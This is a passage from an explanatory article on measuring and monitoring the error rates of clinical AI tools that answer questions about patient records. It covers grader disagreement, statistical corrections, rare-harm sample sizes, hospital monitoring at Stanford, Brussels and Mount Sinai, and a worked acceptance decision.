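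The definitions probably explain much of why clinicians so often skipped the middle label. For detecting risk, "best practice" means that the chatbot recognised signs of suicide risk, and "high potential for harm" means that it didn't. The middle label covers the opposite mistake, in which the chatbot identified a risk that wasn't there, rather than a milder version of missing one. Two clinicians who disagreed about whether a chatbot had asked a clear enough question about suicide therefore had no label between the best and the worst to choose. One serious fault was also enough for the worst label, so a clinician who overlooked it could choose the best label instead.

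A hospital can avoid this by defining each level of severity as a worse version of the one below. For a wrong drug dose, the levels might be no effect, extra monitoring, temporary injury, and permanent injury or death.

The agreement may also be higher than an ordinary hospital could expect, because the clinicians trained together, had feedback after every 30 conversations and all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employs most of the authors. Four automated graders matched the clinicians' settled labels about as well overall, but missed 15% to 23% of the items the clinicians had settled on as having a high potential for harm.

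### Grading the clinician's finished work

Researchers can grade the work clinicians produce with the tool, rather than estimate whether a clinician would notice an error. In Duke's trial of Scout, Gao and colleagues had 20 physicians, nurses and other staff in seven specialties complete forms about patients, for example to prepare for a meeting about cancer treatment. Each person completed ten cases in random order, five with Scout and five with the patient record alone. When using Scout, they were told to verify their work before handing it in.

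A senior physician in each specialty then scored the finished forms from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing which ones involved Scout. An accuracy score of 8 meant no clinically significant errors, and a 7 meant an error of moderate clinical relevance.

| Quality | Average change with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
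| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

The trial was designed to rule out a loss of more than half a point, and it did so for all three qualities. Scout also cut the average time per case from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes.

This design has two advantages over grading the tool's answers. Errors that the clinician catches don't count, so the result reflects how easy errors are to detect. The forms completed without Scout also show how many mistakes people make on their own, which graders can't learn from AI answers alone.

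However, the half-point limit is lenient, because an average loss of half a point could mean that half of the forms fell from 8 to 7 and so gained a clinically relevant error. The actual result for accuracy was better, with an interval that rules out an average loss of more than 0.20, but a loss of that size could still mean that one form in five dropped by a point. Rare, severe errors also have little effect on an average. With about 100 forms completed using Scout, one form that fell from 9 to 0 would lower the average by only 0.09.

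The people in the trial knew that a senior physician would check their work, so they may have verified Scout's answers more carefully than they would on a busy ward. Only one physician scored each form, so there is no measure of agreement between graders, and that physician had also written the task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more evaluators would have strengthened the trial.

An automated grader, GPT-4.1, also checked Scout's own output for all 70 patients. It flagged 51 claims as unsupported and rated none of them as likely to cause even moderate harm. People then checked the output for five patients and found that the record supported 11 of the 17 flagged claims. Some of the real errors repeated old information that newer notes contradicted. For example, a tool might make this kind of error by naming warfarin after a patient has switched to apixaban. The human check did not test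 whether the harm ratings were right.

If a hospital saved both Scout's answer and the clinician's finished form, it could compare them to see which errors the clinicians corrected and which they passed on.

### The case for binary labels

Binary labels are still useful because they are quick to assign. A grader with a good reference answer makes only one decision. Rating severity takes longer, since the grader has to consider who asked, what they might do next and how the patient might respond. Graders who rate severity therefore get through fewer answers in the same time, and a small sample may contain none of the rare errors that matter most.

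Correct and incorrect labels are clear. Two graders can look up whether the record lists apixaban, but there is often no definite answer to whether a wrong dose would hurt a particular patient. Severity words can also mislead because their meaning can change, even within one method. In CREOLA, a "major" error is one that could change diagnosis or management, but a "major" consequence includes the death of a patient.

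Finally, binary labels make comparison easy. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90% after a software update, the problem is obvious, and nobody has to decide first how many wrong dates equal one missed allergy. The comparison is valid only if the definition of "correct" stays the same, as the different meanings of "safe" at Stanford and perhaps at OpenAI show.

These are good arguments for keeping the binary label, but not for using it alone. If a tool answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, a small team can grade the 50 incorrect answers for severity and detectability. That would still miss correct answers that could cause harm, so for every answer, graders should also record whether a clinician who relied on it alone could seriously harm the patient. A hospital could then publish the number of answers in each of the four combinations of correct or incorrect and harmful or harmless, and have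 a clinician review every answer that might cause harm.

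## Estimating error rates and monitoring answers in use

A hospital grades a few hundred answers to estimate how often its AI tool is wrong in the thousands that nobody will grade. Graders also make mistakes, which can outnumber the tool's, so the share of answers they mark incorrect isn't the tool's error rate.

### How grading mistakes distort an error rate

Suppose 100 of a tool's 2,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of 5%. The graders catch 80% of the wrong answers and pass 95% of the right ones, so they mark 80 wrong answers and 95 of the 1,900 right ones as incorrect. They report an error rate of 8.75% (175 of 2,000), and fewer than half of the answers they flagged are wrong.

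The reported rate is too high because right answers are so common that wrongly failing 5% of them adds more errors to the count than the graders miss. For a tool that is wrong more than 20% of the time, the same graders would report a rate that is too low. Grading mistakes also make tools look more alike. A tool with twice the error rate, 10%, would get a reported rate of 12.5%, only about 40% higher.

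If the hospital knows how often its graders make each kind of mistake, it can work backwards:

true error rate = (R − f) / (s − f)

R is the share of answers that graders mark incorrect, s is the share of wrong answers they catch, and f is the share of right answers they mark incorrect. In the example, (R − f) / (s − f) = (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

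The formula's estimate is only as accurate as the values for s and f, which have to come from answers whose correct labels the hospital has already settled. A small mistake in f changes the estimate a great deal, as the table shows for a reported rate of 8.75% and graders who catch 80% of wrong answers.

| Share of right answers that graders fail | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
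| 7% | 2.4% |
| 9% | Below zero |

Estimating f to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers already confirmed as right. The correction also increases sampling error. With 1,000 graded answers, the reported error rate of 8.75% has a margin of about plus or minus 1.8 points, but the corrected rate of 5% has a margin of plus or minus 2.3 points, even if s and f are known exactly. If graders fail right answers as often as wrong ones, s − f is zero and the formula gives no result.

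The formula can also give a wrong rate, with no sign of the error, when the tool changes. Suppose an upgrade removes the obvious errors, so that the true rate falls from 5% to 4%, but graders catch only 60% of the subtler errors that remain. They will report errors in 7.2% of answers. A hospital that still assumes they catch 80% will calculate a true rate of 2.9% and believe that the upgrade removed over 40% of the errors, when it removed a fifth.

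Rechecking labels is usually better than correcting the total. In the original example, a specialist could reread all 175 flagged answers and a random 300 of the 1,825 that passed. The flagged answers would contain 80 real errors. If 3 of the 300 passed answers were wrong, the hospital could expect about 18 errors among all the passed answers. That makes about 98 errors in total, or 4.9% of the 2,000 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.2% to 6.7%. This takes 475 rereadings, but it doesn't depend on an old estimate of the graders' skill, and the hospital learns which flagged answers were wrong.

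### Why rare harms need large samples

A tool may give harmful answers even if a test finds none. If 1% of its answers are harmful, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate when none of n answers is harmful. The limit is roughly 3 / n, which is 1% for 300 answers.

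Between 9 September and 1 December 2025, Stanford's ChatEHR produced 23,633 responses in 16,427 conversations. (The "23,000 sessions" that Shah and colleagues mention elsewhere seem to be responses.) ChatEHR's actual rate of harmful responses is unknown, but the table shows how many there could be at that level of use even after a test that found none.

| Answers graded, none harmful | Harm rate still possible | Harmful answers among 23,633 |
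|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 709 |
| 300 | 1% | 236 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

These limits assume that graders notice every harmful answer. If they notice 80%, a clean sample of 300 allows a rate of 1.25%.

Some pilots use small samples. epocrates, a medical information service, describes one in which physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries for patients leaving hospital. They judged one likely to cause moderate harm and none likely to cause severe harm or death. By the rule of three, the rate of summaries likely to cause severe harm or death could still be as high as 3%, even if the 100 were a random sample.

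Common harms are much easier to measure. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where a model had given clinicians advice, rather than answers to questions about records, between July and September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records (interval 6.5% to 9.3%). If such recommendations had been a hundred times rarer, the same review would probably have found one or none.

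A sample also provides less information if many of its answers concern the same patients. The effective sample size is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of answers per patient, and r measures how alike the results for one patient are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different patients) to 1 (identical). Suppose a hospital grades 300 answers, ten for each of 30 patients, and finds no harm. If r is 0.1, the 300 answers give as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the harm rate could be as high as 1.9% instead of 1%. If r is 0.3, they give as much as 81, and the rate could be as high as 3.7%. The simplest remedy is to grade one answer per patient.

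Hospitals have good reason to grade extra answers to risky questions, but they then have to weight the results by how often each type of question is asked. Suppose a tenth of all questions concern medications, and graders check 300 answers about medications and 300 others. They find 30 errors among the medication answers (10%) and 9 among the others (3%). The raw total is 39 of 600, or 6.5%, but the error rate in daily use is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.7%. The hospital should publish the 10% and the 3% as well, for much the same reason that the cardiac registry study needed both an overall accuracy and an average per question.

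### How Stanford monitors ChatEHR

ChatEHR users can give each response a thumbs up or down and describe any error. About 5% of users did so, and two-thirds of their ratings were positive. If that means 5% of the 1,075 trained users, the ratings came from around 54 people. The share of positive ratings depended on the task:

| Task | Positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Summarise the patient's history | 72.6% |
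| Review cancer history | 74.2% |
| Review heart history | 80.0% |
| Write notes for a team assessment | 91.7% |
| Identify barriers to discharge | 95.6% |

These were the five most common medical tasks, and each had a higher share of positive ratings than the overall two-thirds. The rarer tasks must therefore have done worse on average, so they are a sensible place for a hospital to start looking for weak spots. When Shah and colleagues sorted the same requests by wording, 77.3% of ratings were positive for question answering and 67.3% for summarisation.

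Stanford also checks summaries automatically. Shah and colleagues took 10% of conversations from the first three months of general use. These contained 2,387 responses, of which 719 were summaries. The team's software, adapted from VeriFact, compared each 500-character piece of a summary with up to 200 similar passages from the patient's record, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims: 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. About half had no more than one such claim, so the other half must have averaged around four. The average was 2.49 in an earlier, similar check of 447 summaries from the July 2025 pilot, but a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

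The software's count implies about 16,500 unsupported claims in the roughly 7,100 summaries ChatEHR produced in those three months. But Shah and colleagues don't report comparing this checker with clinicians. Chung and colleagues tested the original VeriFact against clinicians, but the Stanford version uses a different model, different instructions and longer lists of passages. Even a low rate of false alarms could inflate its count considerably. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the supported claims in a summary that had 40 of them, it would add 1.2 unsupported claims, about half of the reported average.

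The check also has large gaps. Question answering accounted for 42.3% of requests, more than summarisation, but the published error counts cover only summaries. For direct answers, the published evidence on quality in daily use is the ratings from that small group of users. Like VeriFact, the software misses omissions, and it can't detect bad advice based on true facts. In the Kenyan study, physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters and hallucinations in 50, so at least 65 of the harmful cases involved no hallucination.

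For ChatEHR's fixed tasks, such as screening patients for transfer, Stanford keeps sets of records for which clinicians have settled the answers. Staff rerun a task's set whenever its model changes, and they periodically extract some of the records again to catch faults in retrieval. A hospital could do the same with a set of patient-record questions. Rerunning the set would catch a sudden failure after an upgrade, but not problems with questions that nobody thought to include.

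### What happened to feedback in Brussels

At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, the 28 pilot physicians rated 47 of the assistant's 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital opened the tool to all its physicians, nurses and students, users rated fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot rate was higher because the pilot attracted enthusiasts, who also knew that researchers were watching them. Between May and October 2025, users gave 90 positive and 100 negative ratings.

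The near-even split doesn't show what share of the answers were bad. Suppose the assistant gave 20,000 answers and 10% were bad. If users rated 5% of the bad answers and 0.5% of the good ones, the hospital would receive 100 negative ratings and 90 positive ones. It would receive the same numbers if half of the answers were bad and users rated 1% of the bad ones and 0.9% of the good ones. Collecting more voluntary ratings wouldn't let the hospital tell these cases apart unless it knew how likely users were to rate each kind of answer.

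A thumbs up doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is correct either. One pilot physician gave a positive rating to an answer but commented that it had misreported the patient's eye operation. Another gave a negative rating to a statement that doctors were considering palliative care. This wasn't in the notes, but the physician added that it was true.

Comments are still useful for finding faults. After physicians complained about omissions, the team traced one omission to pathology results that the hospital's software had not indexed correctly, a problem that could affect many patients. Griot and colleagues recommend estimating how common errors are by sampling conversations systematically and using other models to look for unsafe answers.

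Clinicians' own checks can't replace this sampling. In Kenya, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final documentation. Shah and colleagues also warn that people may verify less as they get used to a tool, and suggest tracking how often users open the source documents. A fall in that rate would be an early warning, even if the tool's accuracy hadn't changed.

### When the same request gives different answers

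Grading an answer tests one output, but the tool may produce a different one next time. Yesil Science's blog post *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York. They evaluated 706 summaries of patient records rather than answers to questions. Epic IP Insights, a tool built into the record system, wrote the summaries.

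The researchers built an automated hallucination detector that splits a summary into single claims. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another 5, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. On the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

Yesil Science treats all the flagged claims as fabricated, but some flags are probably mistakes. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine of 295 claims, about 3%. If they would disagree equally often on the other summaries, the true fabrication rate could be anywhere from 8.7%, if every disagreement is a false flag, to 14.8%, if every one is a missed error. Nine disagreements are too few to estimate that 3% precisely, and allowing for chance widens the range to roughly 6% to 18%. The range may need to be wider still, because the 295 claims came from only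 five summaries.

Seven flags per summary is three times ChatEHR's average, but the two checkers divide text and define errors differently, so the comparison doesn't show which tool is better. The summaries also drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Notes repeat each other so much that this may not be a fault, but the unused notes may have contained something important.

The most important result for graders comes from 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries. Only 32.7% of the pairs (126) were word-for-word identical, and 37.9% (146) matched in meaning, so just 20 of the 259 pairs with different wording were judged to mean the same. The definition of a match must have been strict. One extra fact may have been enough to make two summaries count as different, even if both were accurate.

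The 37.9% therefore shows that a grade given to one summary may not hold for the next, but not how often a grade would change from "correct" to "incorrect". Grades for answers to questions could also vary, especially when the questions are open-ended, though a request for a single test result leaves much less room for this.

To find out whether a tool fails on the same questions each time, a hospital could ask it 50 questions five times each and grade every answer. Suppose two tools are both right 95% of the time. One always fails on the same 5% of questions, while the other has a 5% chance of failing on any question. If a doctor doubts a wrong answer and asks again, the second tool will probably answer correctly, but the first will repeat its mistake. Repeating questions is a poor way to estimate the overall error rate, however, because new questions about new patients provide more information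 for the same grading time.

### Checking a random sample each month

After launch, a hospital could grade 100 random answers a month. If its normal error rate is 5%, it might investigate whenever graders find 10 or more errors. With no change in the error rate, this would happen by chance about one month in 35. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the hospital would have a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and about an 80% chance of noticing within two months.

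A monthly sample of 100 answers is too small to monitor rare severe harms. Even if a year of samples contained none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.25%. The hospital therefore also needs to investigate every reported severe error and search for other answers with the same cause.

### An acceptance decision

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's tool answered 5,000 questions during a one-month pilot, including 1,000 about medications or allergies. The hospital samples 300 answers to those questions and 300 to the others, with no more than one answer per patient.

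Before grading starts, the safety committee sets a limit on the error rate. In each group, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below that limit (for example, 10%), with unresolved answers counted as wrong. A hospital might reasonably choose a figure lower than 10%.

Two clinicians independently grade every answer against the full record. Both mark 534 answers correct and 16 incorrect, and they disagree on the other 50. Their percent agreement is 92%, but their agreement on "incorrect" is only 39%, so the committee doesn't rely on the original labels. The graders and a specialist check the 50 disputed answers against the record again and find 24 correct and 8 incorrect, with 18 unresolved. The specialist also rereads a random 300 of the 534 answers marked correct and finds no errors, so probably at most about 1% of the 534 are wrong.

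| | Medications and allergies | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 273 | 285 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 9 |
| Unresolved | 12 | 6 |
| Error rate if unresolved answers are right | 5% (upper limit 8.1%) | 3% (upper limit 5.6%) |
| Error rate if unresolved answers are wrong | 9% (upper limit 12.8%) | 5% (upper limit 8.1%) |

The overall error rate is between 3.4% and 5.8% when each kind of question is weighted by how often staff ask it. On medication and allergy questions, whether the tool passes depends on how the committee counts the 12 unresolved answers, and it fails under the rule the committee chose beforehand. On other questions, the tool passes however the committee counts the unresolved answers.

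The committee then goes through every answer that could have seriously harmed a patient, including any that graders marked correct.

| Answer | Label | Cause | Who else is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No allergies documented" for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy | Incorrect | The allergy was in a scanned letter that the software couldn't read | Anyone with scanned letters |
| Warfarin given as the current blood thinner after a switch to apixaban | Incorrect | The search ranked an old letter above a newer one | Anyone whose medication has changed |
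| A full medication list that didn't mention a recent severe reaction to an antibiotic | Correct | The doctor asked only for medications | Anyone about to receive a new drug |
| A chest scan reported as normal, although it showed a nodule that needed a follow-up scan | Incorrect | The tool missed a correction added to the report | Anyone with a corrected report |

Three such answers among 300 about medications and allergies suggest about 10 a month, though the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 29. There was only one among the other 300, but staff ask four times as many of those questions, so the estimate is about 13 a month and the true number could be as high as 74. The committee therefore can't treat the nodule as a single unlucky case.

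It had agreed on these conditions before the test:

- **Go live** if both groups are within the limit, and the hospital has found and fixed the cause of every severe error.
- **Restrict use** if only one group is within the limit, or if the hospital can keep an unfixed fault away from patients by blocking certain questions or documents.
- **Stop** if the tool shows one patient's information in another's answer, or if nobody can explain or contain a severe error.

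The committee will let the tool answer questions on topics other than medications and allergies only once the software includes corrections to scan reports and the tool passes a test on 60 patients who have such corrections. If it makes no errors on those 60, its failure rate on corrected reports is probably below 5%. For medications and allergies, staff must use the hospital's own lists until the tool passes a test on 300 new questions.

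The restriction needs a safeguard because software may not recognise every medication question. Shah and colleagues had clinicians check how a model had sorted 100 ChatEHR requests by medical task, and the clinicians agreed with the model only 73.5% of the time on average. Separating medication questions from the rest is easier than sorting requests into hundreds of tasks, but the software will still miss some. The hospital therefore displays the allergy and medication lists beside every answer.

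The committee also writes down what would make it reconsider. Ten or more errors in a monthly sample of 100 lead to an investigation, and a new model or a major change to the search software requires a repeat of the acceptance test. If a severe error recurs after the hospital thought it had fixed the cause, staff switch the tool off that day and search earlier answers for patients who may have been affected.
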